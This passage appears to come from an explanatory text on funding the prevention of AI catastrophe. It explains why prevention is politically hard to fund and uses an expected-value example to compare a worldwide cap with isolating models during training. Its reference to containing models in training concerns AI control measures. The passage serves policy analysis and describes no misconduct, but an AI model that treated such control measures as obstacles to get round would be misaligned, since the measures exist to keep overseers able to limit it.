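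Prevention is also politically hard to fund. *Identifying and Choosing Prevention Strategies*, a teaching text, notes that people might pay any amount to save someone they could name, but the people saved by prevention can't be identified. A politician who funds a data center's security can't show voters anyone it saved. A rescue after a disaster has visible survivors, even if spending the same money on prevention would have saved more people.

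A less effective measure can be the better choice if it is much more likely to be adopted. Suppose a worldwide cap would halve the chance that prevention fails but has a 5 percent chance of adoption. Its expected reduction is 2.5 percent. Isolating models in training might reduce the chance of failure by only 20 percent, but if developers are 90 percent likely to do it, the expected reduction is 18 percent. A campaign for the cap could still be worthwhile if it were cheap or made adoption much more likely, so a funder should compare how much the next dollar spent on each would reduce the chance of failure.
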